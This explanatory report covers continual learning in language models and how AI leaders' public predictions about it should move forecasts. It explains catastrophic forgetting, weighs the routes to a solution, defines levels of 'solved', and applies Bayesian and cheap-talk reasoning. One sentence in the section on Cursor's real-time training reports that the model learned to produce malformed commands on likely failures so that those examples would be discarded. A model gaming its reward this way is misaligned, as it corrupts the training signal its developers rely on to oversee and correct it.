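# How much weight AI leaders' public statements on continual learning deserve as forecasting evidence

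## What continual learning is and how a language model might get it

Continual learning is a system's ability to gain knowledge or skills from experience after its release and retain them without losing earlier abilities. People do this all their lives, but the language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude do it only partly. Since 2024, the heads of the companies that build these models have argued publicly about whether this limitation matters and how soon it will be overcome. Understanding their statements requires knowing how a model acquires knowledge.

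### Training, release and fixed weights

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences another. The weights start out random. In training, the developer runs huge amounts of text through the network, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights so that the network predicts the text better. Further training rewards good answers, using human ratings or automatic checks. Once the company releases the model, the weights normally stay fixed. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a news article for lay readers, explains that a user who tells the model it did a good job doesn't change its weights.

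*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, calls a system frozen if its behaviour does not adapt at all. If a frozen system is asked the same question in January and in June, its answers come from the same probability distribution, whoever is asking. The developer can therefore test the model once, before release, and expect the results to hold, and a malicious user cannot teach it harmful behaviour that then affects other users.

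Unlike a language model, a human employee retains what they learn on the job. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) gives the example of a good video editor, who after six months deeply understands his preferences, the channel and what works for the audience, without anyone having designed exercises to teach these things. A model may start at a higher level than an average person, and it improves within a session. When Patel writes an essay with one and replaces its bad first paragraphs with his own, its later suggestions get better. But the model loses that improvement when the session ends. Patel compares writing longer instructions for the next session to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each make one attempt and leave, so that the next student has only written notes on what went wrong.

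### Catastrophic forgetting

The obvious remedy is to keep updating the weights after release, but a network tends to lose old knowledge as it learns new material, sometimes all of it. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes an experiment by McCloskey and Cohen that helped make the problem known. They trained a network on the 17 single-digit sums that contain a one until it got them all right, then trained it on the 17 that contain a two. Its score on the first set fell from 100 per cent to 20 within five rounds of the new training, to 1 per cent after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. People who learn a second set of word pairs after a first also forget the first set, but gradually.

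The network forgets the ones because it stores all the sums in the same weights. Training on the ones sets the weights to a combination that gets those sums right. Training on the twos then moves the weights to a combination that suits the twos, and nothing in the procedure checks whether the network still gets the ones right. Designers cannot simply remove this sharing of weights, because it also lets a network generalise to cases it wasn't trained on.

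Researchers put a number on the loss by testing the model on every task after every stage of training. One such measure is the "backward transfer" in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026). If $A(i,j)$ is the accuracy on task $j$ after stage $i$, and there are $n$ stages, it equals

$$\frac{[A(n,1)-A(1,1)] + [A(n,2)-A(2,2)] + \dots + [A(n,n-1)-A(n-1,n-1)]}{n-1}$$

This measure takes the model's final accuracy on each earlier task, subtracts its accuracy just after learning that task, and averages the differences. A negative value means the model forgot. The network that learned sums was trained in two stages, and its accuracy on the first fell from 100% to 0%, which gives a score of −100 percentage points, the worst possible.

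Researchers disagree about whether modern models, which are vastly larger, forget as badly. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), cites experiments in which reasoning, reading comprehension and specialist knowledge all declined as models were repeatedly fine-tuned, or trained further on narrower material. The models had 1 to 7 billion weights, and the larger ones declined more. By contrast, *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay by a researcher in the field, notes that developers already train their models in several stages on very different material, which would not work if each stage wiped out the one before. The essay also cites findings that new training interferes less with existing knowledge in larger models that have had broad earlier training.

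Both observations can be true. A developer's later training stages use huge amounts of data, and engineers can mix in old material to protect what the model knew. Hou and colleagues describe a recipe of this kind that kept forgetting close to negligible in models of up to 10 billion weights. A little retraining can also bring back some of the abilities measured as lost. A model that updates itself from one week's work in one office is in a much worse position, because it has few examples and probably no engineer to check what else has changed.

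### Five routes

There are several technical ways, or routes, to let a model keep learning after release, and some of them don't change its weights. The table refers to tokens, which are the words or parts of words that a model processes as single units, and to the context window, which is the amount of text a model can process at once.

| Route | What changes | Where the knowledge sits | How long it lasts | Main difficulty |
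|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer context | The text in front of the model | The context window | Until the session ends | The window is finite, and accuracy can fall as it fills |
| Written memory | Notes and files that the model saves and reads again | A store outside the model | Until someone deletes or rewrites it | Notes omit things, and much skill is hard to put into words |
| Frequent retraining on data from use | The model's weights, for all users together | A new version of the model | Until later training overwrites it | It takes a great deal of data, and the signal from users is noisy |
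| Weight updates per user or per task | A separate set of weights, often a small add-on | The weights of that user or task | As long as the add-on and the model it fits remain in service | Few examples, damage to general ability, the cost of many versions |
| New architectures with a part that learns during use | One part of the network, while it runs | The weights of that part | From a single input to much longer, depending on the design | Published results come from small models |

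Longer context relies on in-context learning, in which a model adapts to material in its current input without any change to its weights. Patel's essay-writing session is an example. Several companies now offer windows of one to two million tokens, and Transformer estimates that two million tokens is about 25 novels. That can hold much of a firm's paperwork, but the model may not use all of it well. Accuracy declines as the input grows, a problem usually called "context rot".

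Written memory carries information over to the next session. Chat products already save facts about their users this way, and some agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) also revise their own instructions and tools. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) gives two reasons for leaving the weights alone: retraining after every session costs far too much, and fine-tuning on a handful of recent interactions erodes general abilities. The weak point of written memory is that a model can easily misjudge what information a fresh copy of itself would need but would not have. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would often undo an improvement that the two of them had worked hard for, because its summary of the session left out the reason for the change.

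Frequent retraining is furthest along at Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company updates its programming model in a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards, computes new weights, tests the result for lost abilities and puts it into service. Cursor reports that one series of these updates raised the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28 per cent, a small gain that further cycles could repeat. Training also taught the model to exploit a flaw in the process. Cursor at first threw out examples containing malformed commands, and the model began to produce such commands when a task looked likely to fail. All users get the same new weights, and Cursor is still only exploring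 versions for single organisations. In a post about Tab, its autocomplete system, Cursor says it is unusual among providers in replacing models throughout the day and training on the data from them.

Updating a model's weights for one user or one task would adapt it directly to a single organisation. The common tool is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. These add-on weights take up about as much memory as a short phone video, and *CLaaS* (2026), which describes a system for learning from feedback in deployment, cites evidence that they reduce forgetting. They suit modest changes better than whole new skills. *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026) describes an agent that keeps its memory in add-on weights and updates them as it works. Its experiments use models with 4 and 8 billion weights, so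 they don't show how well the method would work in the largest commercial systems.

The last route changes the design of the network. In Google's Titans and Nested Learning, for instance, some weights adjust quickly to new information while others hold steady. The model Google built with Nested Learning has at most 1.3 billion weights.

### An agent and a firm's accounting rules

Suppose a firm uses an AI agent to enter its invoices. In the first week, a bookkeeper corrects the agent, explaining that the firm books laptops under 1,000 euros as an expense and spreads the cost of more expensive ones over three years. The agent saves the rule in a file. In week ten, it reads the file and correctly books an 800-euro laptop as an expense, even though its weights haven't changed since release.

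The bookkeeper will probably say that the agent has learned, because it used to get this wrong, someone corrected it on the job, and two months later it gets it right. A machine-learning researcher might well say that it has learned nothing, because without the file it would know no more than on its first day. Published definitions support each view. Transformer's article equates learning with a change to the weights. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) accepts changes to the weights, to stored material outside the model, or to both, as long as the aim is to improve later work and preserve useful earlier abilities.

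Even two people who accept written memory as learning might disagree about an agent that can recite its file perfectly but can't cope with a change or a case the file doesn't cover. For example, the firm could raise its threshold to 1,500 euros, or an invoice could arrive for a 900-euro laptop and a 300-euro docking station, a combination the rule doesn't mention. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* presents a test built around difficulties like these. It measures whether a system revises outdated beliefs, combines new facts with old knowledge and recognises what it does not know.

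A developer might instead train its next model on corrections from thousands of firms, so that the new version books laptops correctly without a file. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new releases and one-off fine-tuning by users from their definition because neither is continuous and autonomous adaptation to experience. Cursor's loop is hard to classify under this definition because each version is a new release, but the releases come several times a day and follow from what happened in use.

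The definition at the head of this section does not mention weights, so the agent with the file qualifies to the extent that its later work improves and its other work does not suffer. *Continual Learning Bench* tests for that improvement directly, using sets of tasks that share a hidden structure, such as the layout of a codebase. Only a system that carries something over from one task to the next can discover that structure. A product with a memory feature can still fail this test. The researcher's criterion is too broad, because some methods meet it by changing the weights in response to each input but then reset them before the next, so the weights retain nothing from the input.

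### Importance, timing and route

A statement about continual learning may address its importance (whether general intelligence, or some particular use of AI, requires it), its timing (when it will arrive) or its route (how a model will come to have it). People disagreed on all three in the discussion under Patel's post of June 2025. Patel called the lack of continual learning a huge problem. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as easily as a human in any white-collar work, and he saw no obvious way to give current models the ability. One of the writers of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, replied that this was their only serious disagreement and put the even-odds date at the end of 2028. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed that learning on the job is very useful, but thought that something else was limiting the models in most useful tasks. He found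 it plausible that models would gain the ability through better in-context learning.

The importance of continual learning is weak evidence of when it will be solved, because a need attracts money and effort without guaranteeing a solution; researchers have known about catastrophic forgetting since the 1980s. People can also predict a date without having a method in mind. The *AI 2027* writer's date of 2028 rested mainly on the expectation that AI would speed up research in general. Nobody can infer a date from a method that works in a network of a billion weights but hasn't been tried in one a thousand times larger. A solution could also matter less than expected. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* treats the subject as very important, yet grants that it is not obviously necessary for any particular goal, since a model may find new results in mathematics while learning the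 field less efficiently than a mathematician would. Someone who dismisses weight updates because longer context will do the job may still think that no system can be generally intelligent without continual learning.

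## What AI leaders have claimed since 2024

The current argument about continual learning started on 2 June 2025, when Patel published the blog post "Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner". AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do the intellectual work people do. Patel was disagreeing with Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two Anthropic researchers who had been guests on his podcast. Bricken had said that even if AI progress stopped, companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years. Patel thought that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear if progress stopped. He argued that a model that never builds up knowledge of its workplace may do many of an employee's subtasks but can't replace the employee.

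He also thought that the ability would change a great deal once it arrived, because copies of one model could work in many different jobs and pool what they learned. A single system would in effect be learning every job at once. He based his even-odds date of 2032, then seven years away, on the pace of the field, noting that the first GPT model had only just come out seven years earlier. He expected plenty of warning, because companies' incentive to release innovations quickly would lead them to release a broken early version before one that learns like a person.

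Within eight months, the heads of several AI companies had spoken about continual learning, some because an interviewer put Patel's argument to them. The table lists the main statements by date. A dash means the quote contains no deadline or no probability.

| Date | Speaker and role then | Venue | Words | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June 2025 | Dwarkesh Patel, podcast host | His blog | "a huge huge problem" | 2032, for human-like learning on the job | 50% |
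| By 30 July 2025 | Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind | Paraphrased by the host of the Big Technology Podcast | "a couple new techniques" may be needed | – | – |
| 30 July 2025 | Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | Big Technology Podcast | "not as difficult as it seems" | – | – |
| 2025 | Nathan Lambert, researcher at the Allen Institute for AI | His newsletter, Interconnects | "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe" | – | – |
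| 17 October 2025 | Andrej Karpathy, AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI | Dwarkesh Podcast | "tractable, but they're still difficult" | About a decade, for AGI | – |
| 25 November 2025 | Ilya Sutskever, chief executive of Safe Superintelligence | Dwarkesh Podcast | Models "generalize dramatically worse than people" | – | – |
| 18 December 2025 | Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | Big Technology Podcast | "infinite, perfect memory" | 2026, as an aim | – |
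| 19 December 2025 | Sholto Douglas, member of the technical staff at Anthropic | No Priors podcast | "solved in a satisfying way" | End of 2026 | – |
| February 2026 | Dario Amodei | Dwarkesh Podcast | "in the next year or two, we also solve that" | February 2028 | "a good chance" |
| February 2026 | Dario Amodei, on an AI as good as a human editor after six months | Dwarkesh Podcast | "maybe more like one to three" years | February 2029 | "50/50" |

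Amodei had earlier given a date for powerful AI in general. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning a very large number of AI systems that each match or exceed a Nobel Prize winner. In February 2026 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he had expected it in 2026 or perhaps 2027, and he allowed for an error of a year or two. His later remarks show that this forecast doesn't depend on continual learning.

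### How the wording changed on the way

Several of these statements circulate in stronger forms than the originals. Amodei's remark of July 2025 is the clearest case. In the interview transcript (The Singju Post, 2025), podcast host Alex Kantrowitz reads out Patel's complaint and asks for a reply. Amodei answers that "we already have maybe some evidence" that this is another problem that is easier than it looks. He expects scale and "a slightly different way of thinking about things" to solve it. When Transformer quoted him six months later, it dropped the "maybe" and dated the remark to August. In gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026), a blog post with machine-written commentary, the remark became an unhedged prediction that the problem would turn out to be easier.

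The missing word matters because Amodei did not describe the evidence. He offered an analogy instead, saying that reasoning had looked like a fundamental obstacle two years earlier and that reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) then overcame it. Some listeners took the remark as a hint about unpublished results at Anthropic, but it could equally have expressed a general expectation that researchers tend to overcome obstacles in AI.

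Douglas's prediction is less well documented. Transformer quotes the phrase about a satisfying solution in 2026 but doesn't name the occasion. A blog post on gu-log places it on No Priors, a podcast hosted by two investors. The show notes for *The 2026 AI Forecast* (Guo and Gil, 2025), a No Priors episode released on 19 December, list Douglas among more than a dozen people who gave predictions for the coming year. Both versions of the quotation include the words "solved in a satisfying way" but differ on the verb before them. The gu-log post also claims that Google DeepMind researchers at a conference in December 2025 expected continual learning to be "fully realized" in 2026. It names no speaker or talk, so a forecaster should leave that claim out.

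Altman was talking about memory, which is narrower than continual learning, because an assistant could remember a user's whole life without getting any better at its work. According to The Independent's *OpenAI boss Sam Altman predicts next big AI breakthrough* (2025), he looked forward to AI that can remember "every detail of your entire life", which OpenAI was working to achieve in 2026. Kantrowitz (2025), in *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win, AI Personalization, Infrastructure Math*, dates the conversation to the week of 18 December and presents the plan as product design, a deeper memory for ChatGPT that would keep people using it. Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the 'Core AI Subscription'* (2025) summarises an earlier talk in which Altman imagined a ChatGPT that holds a user's whole life context, from conversations to emails.

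### Needed for what?

*What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), the abstract of a keynote at a conference on lifelong learning, notes that researchers often call continual learning a major missing component of today's models. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reports that it frequently comes first when researchers list what still separates AI from general intelligence. According to Transformer, Sutskever agreed with Patel about the continual learning bottleneck on Patel's podcast in November 2025. But Sutskever summarised the problem more broadly, saying that the models generalise far worse than people do, which he called "a very fundamental thing". A model could remember all its work and still generalise poorly.

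Amodei accepts that models lack continual learning but disputes how much depends on it. In July 2025 he asked his listeners to imagine a Nobel Prize winner in biology who can't read new textbooks or absorb anything new. One such person would be badly handicapped, he argued, but ten million would still make many discoveries. In February 2026 he went further, saying that the broad knowledge models gain in training, together with what they pick up within a session, "may just be enough" for the country of geniuses, although he didn't know for sure. He was more confident that this was enough to generate trillions of dollars of revenue.

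Amodei's main evidence came from programming. He said that some engineers at Anthropic no longer wrote any code, and that unfamiliarity with the company's codebase was not among the main complaints about Claude Code. Patel objected that programming is unusual, because a codebase is a written record of nearly everything a newcomer has to learn, and few other jobs have one. Amodei replied that if the model can read the codebase and get to work, it has learned within the session what takes a new employee months. Both points seem right. The example shows that some jobs need no separate mechanism for learning, but it is weak evidence about jobs that depend on unwritten knowledge, such as an editor's sense of what an audience will enjoy.

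In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) pointed to the companies that build practice environments to teach models to use a web browser or a spreadsheet. He argued that this work is pointless if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. Amodei replied in February 2026 that the practice isn't meant to cover every skill. Earlier language models began to generalise once developers trained them on a wide enough range of text, and he expects the same from a wide enough range of tasks. This reply weakens Patel's dilemma, because a company may want both broad practice now and learning on the job later.

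In a later essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel gave a reason to doubt that practice alone will be enough. A developer can run a thousand copies of a programming task side by side, but can't do that with an election, a court case or a new business. A training run also doesn't cover how a particular organisation works or the mistakes the model tends to make there. Patel compares the models to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed to take an internship.

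Lambert rejects the framing altogether. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, he argues that we already have AGI and that continual learning as Patel describes it doesn't matter for the current course of AI progress. He expects it to be solved eventually, but thinks the solution will produce a new type of AI. In a passage that Transformer quotes, he says that with continued scaling "we'll get something indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". He is making two separate claims, that AI can progress without the ability and that ordinary scaling will deliver something as good. If the second is right, a forecast that Patel's hypothetical video editor will arrive would come true even if no developer had worked on continual learning as such.

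The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, was less sceptical than Patel about the pace of progress. Transformer quotes him as saying that models stuck near their current level without continual learning would still have a "transformational impact". That is close to Amodei's view, and it is compatible with more of Patel's view than the tone of the debate suggests. Someone can believe both that models will earn trillions and that no model will hold an ordinary office job for a year. When a speaker says that continual learning is or isn't needed, the forecaster has to ask whether they mean for earning large revenue, making discoveries in biology, replacing employees, or meeting some definition of AGI.

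### Three levels of "solved"

The timing claims have a similar gap, because nobody in the table defined "solve". One attempt at a definition comes from a small play-money prediction market, *Will there by a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?*, which put the chance of a breakthrough at 39 per cent. Its rules count a model that loses less accuracy on long inputs than its contemporaries, or one that learns better from mistakes during a task. They require a "major and conceptual" breakthrough and exclude improvement that comes simply from more scaling. Amodei expected the problem to be solved mostly by scaling, so the market could resolve to "no" even if he is right.

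Any definition will favour one view of the problem, so it is safer to write several. A system that fails one of the three levels below cannot pass the next. The numbers are judgement calls, and a forecaster could choose others as long as they are fixed before the deadline.

| Level | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Memory: useful memory across sessions | Independent testers give facts and corrections to a product on general sale, then open new sessions at least 30 days later without repeating them | The product uses the information in 90% of the cases where it is relevant and brings it up in no more than 5% of the cases where it isn't |
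| Work: measured improvement on the job over months | The system does three different kinds of job, outside the company that made it, for six months. Judges who don't know which is which then compare its work on new tasks with that of an otherwise identical copy that has no experience of the workplace | At least 25% fewer errors than the inexperienced copy in each job, with scores on unrelated tasks no more than 2 percentage points lower |
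| Weights: lasting weight updates without forgetting | Testers delete all saved notes and past sessions from a system that passed the work test, wait three months and test it again | The system keeps at least 80% of its advantage, and after 20 or more updates its average loss on earlier tasks is no more than 2 percentage points |

The clause about irrelevant information at the memory level addresses a real problem. *When Memories Get Good* reports that earlier models gave saved notes too much attention when they weren't relevant, and that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, still does. The essay predicts that what it calls prosaic continual learning, built on better notes and longer inputs, will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. Much current research focuses on the memory level. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* observes that the field now largely treats continual learning as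 a problem of managing context.

At the work level, the inexperienced copy is essential. A firm that uses an AI agent for six months will probably receive at least one new version of the underlying model, and its results may improve for that reason alone. Comparing two copies of the same version removes this effect. Where all users share one set of weights, as with Cursor's programming model, the developer would have to supply a version trained without that workplace's data. Improvement counts at the work level whether it comes from notes, longer context or new weights.

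The weight level depends on how a system learns, so it mixes a question about method with one about timing. It is useful because some people mean exactly this by continual learning, but it would be an unfair test of a speaker who expects longer context to be enough. The pass mark allows a little forgetting, since people forget things too.

Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, would require more. He told Transformer that to learn at a human level, a system would have to collect its own training data from arbitrary new experiences, work out what problem it is trying to solve, and take in the new information without overwriting old memories. Current methods rely on people to give the model neatly packaged data. For this reason, Liu was unimpressed by Google's Nested Learning, which he thinks probably just makes the model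 forget a little less. His standard can serve as the top of the scale, which a system reaches if it passes the weight test without anyone selecting or labelling its data or telling it what to learn.

### One prediction, several verdicts

Douglas claims that continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way in 2026. We can apply this claim to the invoicing agent described earlier, which keeps a file of the bookkeeper's corrections. Suppose a fresh copy of the agent makes 12 errors in every 100 new invoices.

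After six months the experienced agent reads the rule about laptops in its file and applies it every time, so the prediction is true at the memory level. But laptops are a small part of the firm's purchases, and the agent still makes 11 errors per 100 invoices. That is 8 per cent fewer than the fresh copy makes, well short of the 25 per cent predicted, so the prediction is false at the work level.

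Now suppose the file is much better and halves the agent's errors, from 12 per 100 to 6. The agent passes the work test if it does as well in other jobs. When the testers delete the file, errors return to 12. The agent has kept none of its advantage, so Douglas's sentence is true at the work level but false at the weight level.

A different agent might use its corrections to update its weights. With the notes deleted, it makes 7 errors per 100, which preserves 83 per cent of the advantage. If it has also forgotten little, it passes the weight test. It would still fail Liu's standard if the bookkeeper had to choose the invoices it learned from. In each of these cases, Douglas and a critic could disagree in good faith about whether he had been right.

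Well-informed people also expected partial success. Patel predicted a broken early version. In the *AI 2027* scenario, developers add a round of training on recent data every week and later every day, with a clumsy version in early 2027 and better ones from the middle of that year. If progress goes like this, the problem won't be solved on a particular day, and whether it counts as solved by a given date will depend on the level of continual learning in question.

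### Four claims as forecasts

Four of the statements are specific enough to turn into forecasts. Each forecast needs an event, a date and a probability, but most of the four statements lack at least one of these, so the forecaster has to supply it.

| Claim | Event to check | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman on memory | An OpenAI product passes the memory test | 31 December 2026 | None given |
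| Douglas on a satisfying solution | Any developer's system passes the work test | 31 December 2026 | None given, stated as a fact |
| Amodei on solving continual learning | An Anthropic system passes the work test | 28 February 2028 | "A good chance" |
| Amodei on the video editor | A client who has worked with each for six months has no preference for a human editor over an AI | 28 February 2029 | 50% |

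Altman's claim is the weakest of the four. He said that OpenAI is working towards "infinite, perfect memory" in 2026, which is an aim, so missing the date wouldn't make his statement false. The phrase is also impossible to test literally, so this report uses the memory level as a modest substitute. If OpenAI's product passes, Altman will have been right about the direction, though perhaps still wrong about "perfect".

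Douglas's prediction is hard to score because it depends on what counts as "satisfying". Chat products were already saving facts about their users when he spoke, so under a loose version of the memory level his prediction was already true. The work level is the lowest reading on which he was telling his listeners something new. He also gave no probability. Read literally, a flat statement means something near 100 per cent, but people who make predictions on podcasts seldom mean that, so scoring him as if he had said 100 is probably harsh.

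The problem Amodei spoke of solving was "a single model learning on the job", and he counted longer context among the possible means. His claim therefore fits the work level, since the weight level would hold him to a method he didn't promise. He gave a range, "the next year or two", and the later end is the fair deadline. "A good chance" is harder to convert into a probability. A miss would count heavily against him if he meant 90 per cent, but it would be unsurprising if he meant 60 per cent, because it would then happen two times in five. Anthropic could also solve the problem privately. The tests above need outsiders with access, so a success inside the company would count as a miss until it granted that access.

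The forecast about the editor is the best of the set because Patel specified the event and pressed for a year. Amodei first said one to two years, then perhaps one to three, and called it a 50/50 hunch. He also gave a probability of 95 to 99 per cent that all this will happen within ten years, which can be scored too. Patel's even-odds date for an AI that learns as well as his human editors was 2032, about three years after the end of Amodei's range, but Patel's event was harder because it required the same ability in any white-collar work. The head of an AI company and a well-known sceptic about continual learning are therefore closer than their phrases "not as difficult as it seems" and "a huge huge problem" suggest. Amodei's answer is also mostly about importance and timing. He expects the AI editor to read past edits, study the audience's reactions and ask the staff questions, and it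 might do all that without any new way of learning.

Patel's later essay describes a scenario for the end of 2027 that could become a fifth forecast. In it, a model works alongside someone for a week and gets a thumbs up, the developer then trains what the model learned into its weights, and most improvement in AI comes from such experience. This would be a success at the weight level, five years before the even-odds date in his original post. But Patel introduced the scenario as what continual learning "might" look like and gave no probability, so we can't tell from it whether he has moved that date.

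### Claims that nobody can score

The other statements in the table lack an event, a date or both. "Not as difficult as it seems" depends on how difficult the problem seems, which varies from one listener to the next. The statement is consistent with a solution in either 2026 or 2035.

As Kantrowitz paraphrases him, Hassabis says how many techniques are missing but not which ones, so any two advances that precede AGI would fit. Karpathy's estimate has the same problem. Transformer quotes him as saying that the field is "three or four or five" big papers away from solving continual learning. Forecasters could identify the big papers only in hindsight, and those papers could take two years or twenty. Karpathy does offer a timeline for agents, by which he means systems one could hire in place of an employee or an intern. Willison explains in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that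 Karpathy thinks "the year of agents" will more likely be a decade. A forecaster could score that prediction in 2035, but it covers much more than learning.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who has co-founded a start-up to build agents that learn from their own experience, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He has a specific algorithm in mind, so his claim is more informative than most about how the problem might be solved. But he gives no date, and his confidence isn't evidence about timing, because a problem can be solvable long before anyone solves it.

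Lambert's claim that scaling will "eventually" produce human-like learning can't be scored because it has no date. It does imply that an ordinary model, larger than today's and with no special mechanism for learning, would one day pass the work test, and that would be a forecast if he gave a date. Amodei said in July 2025 that the economic impact would be very large even without continual learning. This can be checked only if the problem stays unsolved while revenue keeps growing. If Anthropic solves it on the schedule he gave in February 2026, nobody will be able to tell whether his earlier statement was right.

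## How far a statement should move a forecast

A forecaster doesn't have to wait for a deadline to learn something from a prediction. A remark about continual learning can change the probability of an event as soon as someone makes it, and Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change. The forecaster starts with a prior, the probability they gave the event before hearing the remark, and turns it into odds by dividing the chance that the event happens by the chance that it doesn't. A prior of 20 per cent gives odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Then

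$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{statement, if the event is coming})}{P(\text{statement, if it is not})}$$

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, uses this form of the theorem to work out how buyers and investors should interpret information. He calls news neutral if it is equally likely whatever the truth is. Neutral news has a ratio of 1, so it should not change anyone's beliefs. A statement therefore gives listeners no evidence if the speaker would have been equally likely to make it whether or not it was true, even if the speaker is confident, sincere and right.

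### A worked example

Suppose we are forecasting whether a given developer will, by the end of 2027, release a general model that updates its weights from users' work between releases. The developer's chief executive then tells an interviewer that continual learning is nearly solved. Calculating how far that statement should move the forecast requires three inputs. Nobody has measured them, so the values here are assumptions.

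| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Prior probability of the release | 20% |
| Chance of an optimistic statement if the release is coming | 80% |
| Chance of an optimistic statement if it is not | 50% |

The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, which raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.4, a probability of about 29 per cent. Counting gives the same answer. Among 100 developers in this position, 20 will make the release, and 16 of their chief executives speak optimistically. So do 40 of the chief executives at the 80 developers that won't make it. Of the 56 optimists, 16 are right, or about 29 per cent.

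If the last input is 70 per cent, 56 optimists lead companies that will not make the release. Only 16 of the 72 optimists are then right, so the forecast reaches about 22 per cent. This input also limits how far a statement can raise the forecast. If half of all chief executives would be optimistic with no such model on the way, an optimistic statement can raise the forecast only to 33 per cent, even from someone certain to make one when a release is coming.

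The chance that someone would be optimistic anyway therefore needs the most careful estimate, and there are reasons to set it high. The forecasting question covers only learning through weight updates, and the speaker may have another method in mind. A chief executive who thinks longer context or better notes will be enough could honestly say that continual learning is close while expecting no model that learns through weight updates. Leaders may also benefit from sounding optimistic, whatever the state of the research.

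The forecast must also be able to fall. If the interviewer asks about continual learning and the chief executive does not express optimism, the likelihood ratio under the original assumptions is 0.2/0.5, and the forecast falls from 20 per cent to 9 per cent. If a forecaster raises the number after every hopeful interview but never lowers it after a guarded one, the forecast will drift upwards regardless of research progress.

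The prior matters as much as the likelihood ratio. The same optimistic statement moves a forecaster who starts at 5 per cent to 8 per cent, and one who starts at 50 per cent to 62 per cent. A prior from outside the companies is preferable, because a prior built on executives' remarks would count those remarks twice. The post *Perspectives on continual learning* is one possible source. It reports a survey of AI safety researchers' forecasts on the subject and adds forecasts by other experts.

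### Five speakers and one source

Suppose that five executives make optimistic statements, each with a ratio of 1.6. A forecaster who treats them as independent multiplies the odds by 1.6 five times and ends at about 72 per cent. If all five are repeating one source, the ratio applies only once and the forecast is still 29 per cent.

Statements are independent in the required sense if, once we know whether the event will happen, hearing one speaker doesn't help us predict what the next will say. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman gives two examples that fail this test. A guru's devoted followers believe whatever he believes, so a thousand of them are no better evidence than he is. A rumour doesn't become more credible when more people repeat it, if the listener knows that they all accepted it uncritically.

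In most real groups, speakers are only partly independent of one another. For each new speaker, the forecaster should ask how likely the remark was given what earlier speakers had said. Suppose that once one executive has been optimistic, each of the other four is 85 per cent likely to follow if the release is coming and 80 per cent likely if it isn't. Each of those four statements then multiplies the odds by only about 1.06, and all five together bring the forecast to 34 per cent.

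The people who talk about continual learning read the same papers and react to the same podcasts and posts. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues from recent research that learning in the weights may be closer than people commonly assume, and staff at every developer can read that research too. Amodei's remark of July 2025 was a reply to Patel's complaint, and Sutskever agreed with Patel on Patel's own show. Staff also carry opinions from one company to another. Sutskever and Karpathy both helped found OpenAI, which Altman runs. Douglas and Amodei work for the same company and may well have seen the same internal results, so their two forecasts provide little more evidence than one.

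The speakers plainly disagree about how much continual learning matters, so they are not all following one person. But a forecaster who has read the papers should hardly change their forecast when an executive draws the obvious conclusion from them, because the forecast already takes the papers into account.

### Cheap talk

Economists have studied what a listener can learn from someone who knows more and wants something different. Their simplest case is cheap talk, which costs the speaker nothing to produce and nothing if it proves false. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a biased speaker in this position divides the range of possible truths into intervals and reports, in effect, only which interval the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the proof and repaired it. The theorem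 stands.)

An example with invented figures shows why. An executive privately knows the probability that their company will solve continual learning by some date. Listeners initially consider every value from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely. The executive wants them to believe a figure 10 points above the true one. Adding 10 points to the true figure doesn't work, because listeners know about the bias and would subtract it.

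Listeners can rely on two messages, "unlikely" for true values below 30 and "likely" for those above. They estimate the true value as the midpoint of the range, 15 or 65. An executive whose true figure is 30 would like them to believe 40, which is 25 points from either midpoint, and so is indifferent between the messages. One whose true figure is 20 would like them to believe 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, and so says "unlikely". No executive gains by sending the other message. If an executive announces "62 per cent", listeners therefore learn only that the true figure is above 30.

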